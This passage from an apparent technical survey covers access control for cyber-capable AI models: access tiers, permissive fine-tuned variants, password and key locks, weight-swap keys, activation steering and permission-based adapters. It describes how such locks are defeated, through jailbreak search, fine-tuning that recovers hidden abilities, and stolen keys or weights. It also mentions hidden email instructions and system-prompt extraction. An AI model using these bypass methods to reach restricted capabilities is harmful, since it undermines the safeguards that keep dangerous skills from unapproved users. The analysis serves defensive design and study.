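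Approval has no effect until an administrator enables Daybreak for particular employees or API projects, and the employee then enables it for a request. In the Codex app, the employee does this with a switch that is off by default. API requests specify both a model and an access level, and choosing Daybreak Red doesn't move the request to a different model or grant access to one. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, each tier has its own model name instead.

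The switch applies the principle of least privilege to a single user's work. A penetration tester might write an exploit in the morning and summarise a client's emails in the afternoon. If Daybreak is off for the emails, an attacker who hides instructions in one of them can't take advantage of the relaxed refusals. The switch does little against someone who has stolen the tester's account, because the thief can turn it on too.

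Safeguards can also differ between tools. Earlier models keep their previous behaviour in tools that lack the switch. With GPT-6.1 Terra, standard safeguards apply to software that leaves out the access setting and to any software that uses an alternative interface called Chat Completions. A firm should therefore check each tool its staff use for unexpected refusals and for relaxed safeguards left on by mistake.

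### Two ways to unlock GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's August release allows an unusually direct comparison between relaxing filters and training a permissive variant. Blue users got GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber filters removed, while Red users got GPT-5.6-Cyber, a further-trained version of Sol. The extra training was meant to make the model refuse certain high-risk requests less often and to improve it at tasks such as finding unknown flaws and combining exploits.

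OpenAI measured refusals on requests involving advanced work, such as bypassing a login or turning limited access to a computer into full control. The results were:

- GPT-5.6 Sol with all safeguards on: 1.5% completed
- GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue: 2.0%
- GPT-5.5-Cyber: 57.3%
- GPT-5.6-Cyber: 95.0%

Removing the filters added half a percentage point, so nearly all the blocking of these requests came from Sol's own refusals. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a tool that bypasses Keychain (Apple's password store) and decrypts cookies saved by Chrome. Sol refused with and without the filters, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, but GPT-5.6-Cyber answered.

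Blue is still useful for finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. The system card reports that, in separate tests of these tasks, Blue raised completion to 100% for both Sol and Astra. The hospital's staff mostly need this sort of help. Sol is trained to refuse requests for help breaking into live systems, so a firm that needs such help would have to move to the permissive variant.

GPT-5.6-Cyber did not turn out to be the better model for every task:

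| OpenAI's test | Task | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into a working exploit | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Zero-day evaluation | Find unknown flaws in open-source software, demonstrate their worst effects and judge their severity | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Vulnerability Discovery and Report Writing | Find serious flaws in a codebase, prove they are real and report them clearly | GPT-5.6 Sol |
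| ExploitBench, up to 300 turns | Develop a flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into a full exploit | GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue |

ExploitBench is harder than ExploitGym because more of the target's defences stay on and the model gets less information about the flaw. Within the standard limit of 300 turns (rounds in which the model acts and sees the result), relaxed Sol performed best and used fewer tokens for the tasks it solved. The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason longer, so it may have needed more time.

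OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points on report writing because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. This matters because a client needs a clear report to fix what the testers found. Additional training can make a model worse at things its developer wasn't trying to change, whereas removing a filter leaves the model unchanged.

These results support OpenAI's advice that most teams should start with Blue. The permissive variant is worth its extra risk when the general model refuses work the team is entitled to do, but the case for it is weaker when the general model already attempts the task.

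### What a completion rate measures

The completion rate in OpenAI's August test measures willingness, so estimating how often a user gets help that works requires a measure of skill as well:

share of requests with working help = share attempted × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose that half of all attempts succeed for either model. Sol with Blue would give working help on 2.0% × 0.5 = 1% of these requests, and GPT-5.6-Cyber on 95.0% × 0.5 = 47.5%. Almost all the benefit would come from attempting more requests. On ExploitBench, by contrast, relaxed Sol must have attempted many of the tasks to lead, so its result reflects skill much more.

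The rate also depends heavily on which requests OpenAI put in the test. OpenAI created the test to measure the drop in refusals with GPT-5.6-Cyber, so it had good reason to include requests that Sol refuses. A test of everyday security questions would have shown a much smaller gap, so the 2.0% is not an estimate of how often a Blue user gets an answer in ordinary work.

A higher rate is not always better, because a model with no guardrails, which would write ransomware for anyone, would score close to 100%. The rate measures a reduction in over-refusal only if approved users should be able to make every request in the test. Checking whether GPT-5.6-Cyber still refuses what OpenAI forbids to everyone requires a separate test made up of forbidden requests.

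### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* describes it as a version of Astra trained to find flaws, test how attackers could exploit them and help fix them. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the training also taught the model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Astra, the general model GPT-6 Cyber is based on, scored 42.4%, according to ENTER.CO's *GPT-6 Cyber*. Astra therefore beat the previous specialised model by 10.3 percentage points, and the specialised training added another 6.1. Moving from Sol, the previous general model, to Astra probably added more than 10.3 points, since GPT-5.6-Cyber had beaten Sol on this test. If OpenAI ran all these tests in the same way, most of the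 improvement came from the new base model.

Within one generation, OpenAI's general model became better at writing exploits than a variant the company had reserved for vetted users. A developer therefore can't treat the specialised model as the only dangerous one. The general model's guardrails now have to limit access to that greater skill.

The gap was much wider on RemoteExploitBench, which uses known flaws in applications such as GitLab, PostgreSQL and Jenkins. Companies use these to store code, run databases and automate software builds. IT-Administrator's *OpenAI schickt GPT-6 Cyber auf Bug-Jagd* says the tests took place in a controlled environment. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused every one. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, where it couldn't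 get an exploit to work remotely. One failure at a 95% success rate implies that the benchmark had only about 20 tasks.

Astra scored zero because it refused, not because it lacked the skill. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra, at the same Daybreak Blue access level, had scored 100% on another exploit benchmark, ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the software flaws in ExploitBench during training, so it built a new set of 20 that had become public more recently. Astra still wrote working exploits far more often than Sol.

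One possible explanation is that Blue permits work on a local copy of software but not attacks on a remote service. OpenAI's examples from May follow the same distinction. But Help Net Security describes ExploitGym as a test against remote targets too, and Astra attempted enough of it to score 42.4%. The wording of the tasks may have made the difference, or OpenAI may have run ExploitGym with fewer safeguards. Either way, a user can't predict from Astra's skill which tasks it will accept.

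A web penetration test better shows the difference in skill. GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws in web applications without seeing their source code, while Astra found 32.0%. All these figures come from OpenAI. They suggest that specialised training makes a moderate difference to skill and a very large difference to which tasks the model will attempt.

GPT-6 Cyber still runs behind filters. Help Net Security reports that these include monitoring for actions outside the user's authorisation and checks that block high-risk assistance. OpenAI worked with Dragos, an industrial security company, to test these protections on requests that progressed from exploring a network to extracting sensitive data and operating devices without authorisation. IT-Administrator reports that OpenAI does not aim to block every such request, because this would obstruct legitimate security work.

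With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI relaxes the filters around Astra, which still refuses the riskiest requests. With GPT-6 Cyber, it has trained away many of those refusals and depends more on filters, monitoring and careful selection of customers. A thief who copied both models' weights would escape the filters, and would have fewer refusals left to remove from GPT-6 Cyber than from Astra.

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the same level as Astra and one above GPT-5.6-Cyber. It first released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of Red customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers the same day. Staggering releases this way lets OpenAI watch how a few customers use each model before offering it more widely.

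### One model at two levels of safeguards

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a simpler case than Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, because Mythos is the same model as Fable with fewer guardrails. The product name serves as an access profile, since the server only has to check whether an account may use Mythos.

Because the two products share a model, it is easier to measure how much the safeguards hinder legitimate work. If testers gave both products the same legitimate tasks, they could attribute a consistent shortfall in Fable's results to its safeguards. Comparing Sol with GPT-5.6-Cyber in this way would not separate the effect of refusals from the effect of extra training.

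The disadvantage is that a user who gets past Fable's guardrails can use abilities that Anthropic reserves for Mythos customers, as Amazon's researchers partly did in June. Anthropic could respond with a new classifier, without retraining the model. But the two products had the same skills throughout, so Anthropic could fall back on a weaker model only by sending the request elsewhere, as it did with virology questions.

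### A refusal boundary that moves

OpenAI also trained Astra to follow a stricter refusal boundary, which the server can turn on for accounts that OpenAI has assessed as higher risk. Astra then refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests (those with both defensive and offensive uses) that the standard policy allows. OpenAI gives its monitors more context about these users, so that they can recognise an attack spread over several conversations.

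This is more flexible than training a separate variant, because one set of weights can behave in two ways. It is also less drastic than a ban, because if OpenAI suspects an account but can't prove anything, it can withhold help with exploits and still let the user write ordinary code. But the method depends on identifying the right accounts, and an attacker with a new account would start at the standard boundary.

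Astra has a similar setting for biology. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.977 for responding safely at the stricter boundary. At the standard boundary, it scored 0.998 on severe requests and 0.970 on dual-use ones. Comparing these scores can't show how much safer the stricter boundary is, because it forbids more and so fewer answers count as safe.

The effect on legitimate users is harder to judge. At the standard boundary, Astra avoided refusing 97.8% of harmless biology requests, compared with 98.9% for Sol. The same figure for the stricter boundary would show how often Astra refuses harmless requests from a scientist whose account OpenAI has flagged by mistake.

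If the refusal boundary can move only towards caution, an attacker has less to gain by tampering with it. Presumably the server sets the boundary through a signal that the user can't edit. If a flagged user suppressed that signal, Astra would return to its standard refusals, and the user would get no more help than any other customer. A signal that loosened refusals could save a developer from training a separate permissive variant, but anyone who stole or forged it would get the restricted capability, so the developer would have to protect it like a password.

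## Locking capabilities behind passwords and keys

OpenAI's movable refusal boundary can only make Astra more cautious. Researchers have also trained models in which a credential unlocks a restricted capability. Because the lock is in the weights, one model could serve both the public and the hospital's testing firm, with only the firm holding the credential. The credential may be text in the prompt, a recipe for rearranging the weights, or a permission that the server passes to the model.

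### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) is about safety testing rather than access control. A tester may underestimate a model that has a dangerous ability but doesn't show it, so the researchers trained models with hidden abilities and then tried to bring them out.

Each password-locked model was trained to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. In the coding task, the locked model and the strong model both started from Deepseek-7B-Coder, which has about 7 billion weights, while the weak model was Pythia-1B, which has about 1 billion. The locked model could write good code, but without the password it wrote code about as badly as Pythia-1B. A tester who only sent it prompts, without knowing the password, would have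 concluded that it lacked the ability.

The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, without using the password. For tasks with long answers, such as coding and maths, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a worked solution.

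Unlocking one subject also tended to unlock others, even when each had its own password. This is a serious problem for access profiles. If a developer locked exploit writing and virology separately, someone who could fine-tune the model on examples of exploits might recover some of the virology too.

An attacker without good examples can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and learns from the successful ones. This often worked when the locked model occasionally succeeded, but it worked poorly in maths, where the model imitating Pythia rarely found a correct solution to learn from. The method may suit exploit writing better than virology, because an attacker can run an exploit to see whether it works, while checking a laboratory protocol takes much more time and skill.

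Locking a model during its original training made it only a little harder to unlock than locking it later by fine-tuning. In a toy task with 18-million-parameter models, those locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock.

Ordinary users can't fine-tune a hosted model, so the main question is whether they can get around the password with a clever prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to prevent this. *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) trained models to refuse requests on a locked subject unless given the password, then attacked them with programs that search for jailbreaks. The strongest program succeeded on 68% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the locked subject.

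Those rates probably overstate the danger from ordinary users, because the attacker had a copy of the locked model to practise on, and simple hand-written jailbreaks didn't work. He and his colleagues also counted any answer without words such as "sorry" as a success, even if it was useless. They were presenting a rival method based on adapters.

They also found that locking several subjects at once weakened the lock. With maths and SQL (a database language) both locked, one model still scored 0.35 on maths, compared with 0.40 before any locking. A developer who wanted to control four restricted capabilities independently would need a more reliable lock.

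### SudoLM's secret key

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, designed a password specifically for access control. Their key is a string of 10 random tokens, placed in the system prompt (the instructions that a model receives before the user's message). They trained the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected:

- For a restricted question with the key, the model should prefer a full answer to a refusal.
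- For a restricted question without the key, it should prefer a refusal to a full answer.
- For an ordinary question, it should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal.

The training method is direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. For a restricted question x with the key k, the model minimises

loss = −log σ( β log [f(y₁ | k, x) / f₀(y₁ | k, x)] − β log [f(y₀ | k, x) / f₀(y₀ | k, x)] )

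Here y₁ is the preferred answer and y₀ the rejected one. f is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and f₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it. β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss for ordinary questions has the same form without k, and training minimises the sum of the two losses.

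When training starts, f equals f₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the full answer 20 times as likely and the refusal one-twentieth as likely. The expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × (log 20 + log 20) ≈ 0.60, and the loss falls to about 0.44.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on questions from an online medical forum, treating all medical knowledge as restricted. Their version of Llama 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, correctly answered or refused 99.8% of the test questions. With the key, its medical answers scored 92.5 out of 100, slightly higher than the 91.8 achieved with ordinary fine-tuning on medical data. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 65.2 to 63.9, but ordinary fine-tuning alone produced most of that drop.

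The lock worked less well on specific facts. In a second test, the restricted knowledge was facts about a tenth of a set of fictional authors, and the model had to answer questions about the rest as usual. Accuracy ranged from 94.8% to 98.1%, but a model that answered every question would have scored 90.9%. That baseline implies that the test had ten questions the model should answer for every one it should refuse.

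With that mix, the published scores imply that the Llama 3 version answered about 43 of the 400 restricted questions (11%) without the key. The smaller of two Llama 2 versions answered about 69 (17%), and the larger about 5 (1%). The paper also reports that the models refused every restricted question when given a wrong key. These results are hard to reconcile unless a wrong key makes a model refuse more often than no key does.

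The wrong-key test used 10 keys at each of three lengths. Guessing a key is unrealistic anyway, since Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ keys that are 10 tokens long. The robustness tests did not include jailbreaks or fine-tuning, the two methods that defeated earlier password locks.

### A key that rearranges the weights

A password in the prompt poorly protects a model that anyone can download and fine-tune. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, a 2025 design, therefore adds secret transformations inside the model, so that requests without the key get a dummy response. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) move the credential out of the prompt with a design they call a tiered language model. Everyone receives the same weights, and the key is a list of weights to swap.

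Each swap exchanges two parts of the network in different layers. Most of these parts are single neurons, with their incoming and outgoing weights. The rest are attention heads, which determine what information a model takes from earlier in the text. The key for a model with 180 million weights has 878 neuron swaps and two head swaps, which together move about 5% of the weights. The weights keep their values, but the network computes something different because they are in new places.

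A developer can't add such a key to a finished model. When the researchers randomly swapped 5% of the weights in Qwen-3-8B, an open-weight model, its MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. They therefore train both arrangements from the start, in two stages:

1. The model learns from public text in both arrangements. The swappable weights learn only from the keyed arrangement, while the rest learn from both. The public arrangement can't adjust the swappable weights to suit itself, so it comes to rely more on the others.
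2. The developer freezes the other weights and trains the swappable ones on restricted material, using only the keyed arrangement. The swappable weights are also part of the public model, so this training could change its behaviour.

To limit that change, the second stage minimises

error on the restricted material + β × drift in the public model

where drift measures how far the public arrangement's predictions on ordinary text have moved from those it made before this stage. With β set at 0.1, the keyed arrangement of a model with 650 million weights learned Spanish while the public arrangement showed no improvement. In another test, the keyed arrangement of the smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies perfectly and the public arrangement recalled none.

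Unlike a permissive variant, the keyed arrangement needs no second copy of the model. Training it adds about 5% to the original training compute if the keyed arrangement is used in only one step in 20. The public model also needs about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model to reach the same quality.

### The size of the key

El Feghali and colleagues compared the key with a LoRA adapter that did about as well on Spanish:

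| Model's weights | LoRA adapter | Key | Adapter size ÷ key size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 3 MiB | 5.85 KiB | 560 |
| 650 million | 11 MiB | 12.71 KiB | 859 |
| 100 billion | 1.9 GiB | 265.58 KiB | 7,378 |

The key is smaller because an adapter stores new weight values, while a key only lists which existing weights to swap. The figures assume an ideal encoding that the researchers did not build, and the last row is calculated for a model they did not train.

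They worked out the key's size by counting the possible keys. If a model has N swappable positions and the key makes k swaps, the number of keys is

N! / [(N − 2k)! × 2ᵏ × k!]

With four positions and one swap, there are 24 / (2 × 2 × 1) = 6 possible keys. The smallest key in the table is 5.85 KiB, or about 47,900 bits, so there are about 2⁴⁷⁹⁰⁰ possibilities. That is too many to guess, but a small key is easier to leak. An approved user could email the key for a model with 100 billion weights as an attachment.

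### Attacks on the public model

In the most important test, the attacker had the published weights and half of the 400 biographies, but not the key. The attacker fine-tuned the public arrangement on that half to see whether the model would also recall the other half, as password-locked models had regained hidden abilities. Even after 100 passes through the data, the model recalled none of the missing biographies. It also learned the available half no faster than models that had never seen any of them.

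This is much better than the result for password locks, but the two tests differ in whether learning one example helps a model with others. Learning one invented person's salary does not help it learn another's, whereas learning to write one exploit helps it write the next. El Feghali and colleagues did not run the extraction attack on a skill such as Spanish, which the locked model might relearn unusually quickly.

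Knowing part of the key didn't help much either, since accuracy stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the swaps. But accuracy may be too coarse a measure, because a partly correct key could slightly improve the model's predictions without producing any right answers. An attacker could use such improvements to search for the rest of the key.

The training also tended to give swappable neurons smaller weights than others, so a simple detector could pick out many of them, though it couldn't tell which ones to pair. The researchers say they have not tried some attacks, including a structured search for the swaps, and they offer no mathematical proof of security. Their models are also far too small to test a dangerous capability realistically.

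### Steering by permission

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is how to control what a model reveals from documents already in its prompt. For example, when the hospital's own assistant reads patient records, a doctor may see a diagnosis, while an accountant may need only the bill. PERMIT controls what the model reveals to each user by changing its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next.

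They compared hidden states for the same question and document under different permissions. Most of the differences lay along a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 directions out of 3,584 accounted for 80% of the variation. Permit therefore learns a small matrix R that picks out the relevant directions, and changes a hidden state h in three steps:

- It computes z = Rh, a short summary of h along those directions.
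- It computes z′ = Wz + b, where W and b are small sets of weights learned for each permission.
- It replaces h with h + αRᵀ(z′ − z), which carries the change back into the full hidden state. The number α sets the strength of the change.

The rest of the model stays frozen. The test data covered four hospital roles, with four permission levels for each. The leakage rate below is the share of answers that revealed something beyond the user's level, and the F1 score measures how well answers included the permitted facts:

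| Model and method | Leakage | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no control | 96.8% | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, permissions stated in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.832 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Permit | 0.0% | 0.828 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no control | 97.0% | 0.773 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, permissions stated in the prompt | 42.2% | 0.538 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Permit | 2.5% | 0.804 |

When users claimed to be administrators or told Llama to ignore its rules, leakage was 1.0% with Permit and 14.0% with written permissions. Raising the steering strength α much above 0.5 also suppressed information that users were allowed to see.

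Leaving a diagnosis out of the prompt is still the safest way to keep it from an accountant. Permit, a steering method, is more useful when permitted and forbidden details are hard to separate. Sun and colleagues present it as an addition to ordinary access control. They tested it on hospital records rather than on skills such as writing exploits, so it is unclear whether the same steering could lock a dangerous ability.

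### Stolen keys and revocation

The three designs protect against different adversaries:

| Design | Ordinary user | Approved user who misuses or shares access | Someone who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password in the prompt, including SudoLM | Stops guesses, but optimised jailbreaks beat similar locks | No protection | Little protection, since a few examples can undo similar locks |
| Tiered model | Probably strong protection, though untested against jailbreaks | No protection | Resisted the attacks tried on small models |
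| Permit | Little leakage in the tests | Limits the user to their own permission level | No protection, because the holder can leave out the steering |

A SudoLM key can leak whenever a user sees it, and everyone who learns it gets the same access. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their single fixed key allows only two levels of access and is hard to update. Replacing it requires retraining the model and cuts off every honest user of the old key.

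A developer running the model on its own servers can avoid much of this. The server could add the password to approved requests and remove it from anything a user types, so users never handle it. Revoking access would then mean changing an account setting. A user might still get the password by tricking the model into repeating its system prompt, but it would be useless as long as the server kept removing it from user input.

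Permit has no secret to steal, because the server supplies the permission with each request. To revoke access, the hospital changes the employee's role in its records. Errors in those records can give people the wrong permissions, and someone who steals a doctor's login gets the doctor's permissions.

Access is hardest to revoke when a tiered model has been published. Once someone has both the weights and the key, the developer can't take either back. Changing the key would probably require repeating the original training, because swapping weights in a finished model damages it. Even then, the old key would still unlock the old weights. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) proposes a separate adapter for each access group, which a developer can withdraw without changing the base model. This works only while the developer controls the adapters.

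Even on a private server, a tiered key doesn't fully protect against theft. If the developer stores the key separately, a thief who copies the stored weights gets only the public arrangement. But the current software applies the key by physically rearranging the weights, so a thief who copies the server's memory while the key is applied gets the unlocked model.

The tiers are also cumulative, so a user with access to the third tier also gets the first two. This could suit levels of security clearance, but the hospital's testers and a vaccine laboratory would each need a key that unlocks only their own field. El Feghali and colleagues did not test keys of that kind.

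### When a key is better than a filter

On a developer's own servers, a filter is usually simpler than a key because the developer can change it without retraining the model. Liu and colleagues object that a filter may block a whole answer because part of it is restricted, even when the rest would have helped. The concern is reasonable, but they did not compare SudoLM with a filter, so they have not shown that a key reduces over-refusal.

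A key has a clearer advantage when the model itself refuses approved users' requests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did after OpenAI removed its cyber filters. The key could then replace a separately trained permissive variant. To justify this, a developer would need to show that the locked model resists jailbreaks as well as an ordinary model trained to refuse, and that, once unlocked, it helps approved users as well as the separate variant would.

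A key is most useful when the model has to run outside the developer's control. The hospital might want to keep patient data on its own machines, where anyone with administrator access could delete a filter. A tiered key would be worth using there if it worked for a realistic skill in a large model and survived attacks designed to break it. Teaching the locked model the restricted skill should also take as much effort as teaching a model that never learned it.

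Even then, the developer would have to accept that a leaked key can't be revoked. That risk might be tolerable for a cyber skill that open-weight models will soon match, but it would be much harder to justify for knowledge that could help someone make a dangerous virus.

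## Unlocking and locking capabilities with adapters

A developer has to plan a tiered key before training the model, but can train an adapter for a finished model and attach it only for some users. The adapter may supply knowledge, remove refusals or add them. These designs would look alike to the hospital's testing firm, because in each one the model helps with exploits when someone logs in with the right account. However, they differ greatly in what a thief would get by stealing only the base model.

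### Three designs

An adapter can add knowledge that the base model never learned, such as virology for an approved vaccine laboratory. It can also stop the base model from refusing tasks it can already do. This has much the same effect as a permissive variant, but the adapter is a far smaller file.

An adapter can also add refusals. The base model then answers questions about exploits freely, and the server attaches the adapter for everyone except the firm.

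| What the adapter does | Who gets it | What someone with only the base model has | If the server fails to attach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies knowledge | Approved users | A model that lacks the knowledge, apart from what it can work out or relearn | An approved user gets a poor answer |
| Removes refusals | Approved users | The full ability, behind a trained refusal | An approved user gets a refusal |
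| Adds refusals | Everyone else | The full ability, with no refusal in that field | A stranger gets the restricted capability |

Which file the developer has to guard therefore depends on what the adapter does. An adapter that supplies virology capabilities must be kept secret, though the base model could even be public. A thief would gain nothing from an adapter that adds refusals, but the base model is dangerous without it, so the developer has to guard the base model instead.

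If a thief already has the base model, stealing an adapter that removes refusals only saves them the work of training their own. For comparison, *Adaptive Minds* (2025) reports that training a reasoning adapter for a model with 9 billion weights took roughly three to six hours on one graphics processor.

Only the first design keeps the ability out of the base model, so it matters whether an adapter can hold a new skill. *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (2026) describes using adapters to teach synthetic languages to a 35-billion-parameter model. The training data came from ordinary programming exercises translated into the new languages. A model that can already program only has to learn a new notation, which is probably much easier than learning virology from scratch.

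*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the more general objection that a model's knowledge is spread across the whole network, so nobody can cleanly separate the restricted part from general ability. This is a strong argument against cutting a capability out of a finished model. It is weaker against an adapter that supplies facts the base model never saw, since there is nothing to cut out. But such an adapter still relies on the base model's general skills, which every user gets.

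### AdapterSwap

Most work on adapters that supply knowledge concerns private documents. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cardiologist and a finance employee at a hospital who both ask how much the average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist is allowed to see patient records and the finance employee is allowed to see payroll and supply spending, so the model should draw on different data for each.

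AdapterSwap handles this in four steps:

1. The organisation sorts its documents by who may read them and trains one LoRA adapter on each group. Large groups can be divided further.
2. When a question arrives, a retriever turns it into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It ranks the adapters by how closely the question resembles sample documents from each group.
3. The server excludes every adapter that the user has no permission to use.
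4. It attaches the highest-ranked adapter that remains.

The researchers tested this on pages from 21 websites, including a hotel-booking service, newspapers and scientific journals, with one adapter for each site. The model read the first half of a page and had to predict the second. They scored it by perplexity, which is

exp(−average log-probability that the model gave to each correct token)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and the scores for four models from 2023 and 2024 were:

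| Model | Without access to the right adapter | With access |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 16.1 | 4.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 68.0 | 3.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.2 | 2.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 1.9 |

For Mistral, this corresponds to a typical probability of 1/1.9 ≈ 53% for each correct token with access, and 1/28.2 ≈ 3.5% without it.

The gap partly reflects memorization, because the test pages came from an adapter's training data. It may also overstate the lock's value, because users without access got the best of the other 20 adapters instead of the plain base model, and an unsuitable adapter can make a model worse. When Fleshman and colleagues averaged the three highest-ranked adapters, Gemma's perplexity rose to 1,456.

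Approved users also depend on the retriever to choose the right adapter. It ranked that adapter first between 69% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. If it had always chosen correctly, Mistral's perplexity would have been 1.4 instead of 1.9.

AdapterSwap guarantees that a withheld adapter has no influence on the answer, whatever the prompt, because its weights take no part in the computation. But the guarantee covers only the adapter, so users can still get a fact it was trained on if that fact also appears on a permitted website or in the base model's training data.

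### Retrievers that reveal too much

The retriever can leak information because it learns from samples of every group, including groups that a given user may not see. *SEQR* (2025) concludes that organisations with strict security needs cannot train a router across protected data, because attackers can extract information about training data from a model. SEQR avoids training a router by picking the adapter that responds most strongly to the input.

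*LoRAWeaver* (2026) also avoids training a router, but compares the direction of each adapter's response instead of its strength. It stores a summary of each adapter's typical response, called a prototype, so the organisation can share prototypes without sharing the underlying text. According to the paper, a prototype may still preserve some information about that text. This is probably a minor risk for a virology adapter, since the subject's existence is no secret. It matters more for a hospital whose documents reveal which patients it treats.

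*AC-LoRA*, a system for company chatbots, stores each adapter with representations of its documents. It selects adapters that the user has permission to use and whose documents are similar to the question. If it selects several, it combines their responses, weighted by similarity, again without training a router. In tests on two datasets, it matched or beat leading methods of mixing adapters. Its claim of strong isolation, like AdapterSwap's, depends on keeping forbidden adapters out of the computation.

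### Measuring leakage between domains

It is easy to prove that a design keeps an adapter out of the computation, but mistakes are easy to make when implementing it in software. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) therefore designed an audit in *Permissioned LLMs*. The auditor logs in as a user with access to one domain, such as patient records, and asks a question about it. The auditor then asks the same question as a user without that access and compares the responses. If access control works, the responses should differ.

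They propose two ways to measure the difference. The Utility Gap Index compares the quality of answers:

utility gap = | score with the domain's own adapter − score with another domain's adapter |

The index averages this gap across all pairs of domains. The second measure, the Domain Distinguishability Index, uses membership inference attacks, which use a model's probabilities to infer whether it trained on a given text. The auditor tests whether the attack can separate the active domain's training data from another domain's. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

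The researchers ran both measures on Llama 3.1 and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion weights. One of their five datasets was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When one domain was active, the attacks separated WMDP's domains almost perfectly, scoring between 0.98 and 1.00.

Jayaraman and colleagues prefer distinguishability because it stays high even when the utility gap is small. For a restricted capability, this is a reason to distrust the measure, because a developer who used it alone could conclude that a lock works when it withholds nothing useful. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, the best attack scored 1.00 for distinguishability, but the utility gap was close to zero, so users got almost equally good answers with the wrong adapter. The gap was small because the researchers had split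 PubMedQA into ten artificial domains with much the same content.

The utility gap is closer to what the developer needs to know, but it doesn't show the scores themselves. A gap of 0.34 could mean that approved users answer 84% of questions correctly and others 50%, or 34% and 0%. The developer would also need the score of the base model alone.

The formal definition of correct access control has the same problem. A system meets the definition if it answers using only the user's permitted adapters and the shared parts of the model. Any knowledge already in the base model counts as shared, so a system could meet the definition even if its base model gives untrusted users instructions for writing exploits.

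### Users who need several adapters

The hospital's testers might need one adapter for finding flaws and another for writing exploits. Jayaraman and colleagues tried three ways of giving a user more than one domain. Activate runs all the permitted adapters and averages their outputs. Merge combines their weights in advance. Union trains a new adapter on the combined data. The table gives the accuracy gaps for the Llama model when users had access to two domains, with higher figures meaning that permission made more difference:

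| Dataset | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA, difficult science questions | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1, news articles | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Activate and Merge did worse mainly because separately trained adapters interfere with one another, so approved users lost much of the benefit. With more than two domains, Activate's performance collapsed. In *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, Zhang and Zhou (2025) propose confining each adapter to directions at right angles to those of the others, so that merging does less damage.

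Union avoids the interference but may need an adapter for every combination. Four capabilities have 15 non-empty combinations, and ten have 1,023. Sun and colleagues argue that schemes with an adapter for each domain scale poorly for this reason. This matters more for a large company with hundreds of roles than for a model developer. Anthropic's cyber programme has three tiers and OpenAI's has two, so a developer could train one adapter for each profile it offers.

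### How Locket adds refusals

Locket, the system that He and colleagues compared with password locks, uses adapters that add refusals. They designed it for a commercial service in which customers pay to unlock features such as maths or coding, though they suggest it could also lock dangerous capabilities. The base model has all the features, and the server attaches a locking adapter for each one the customer has not unlocked.

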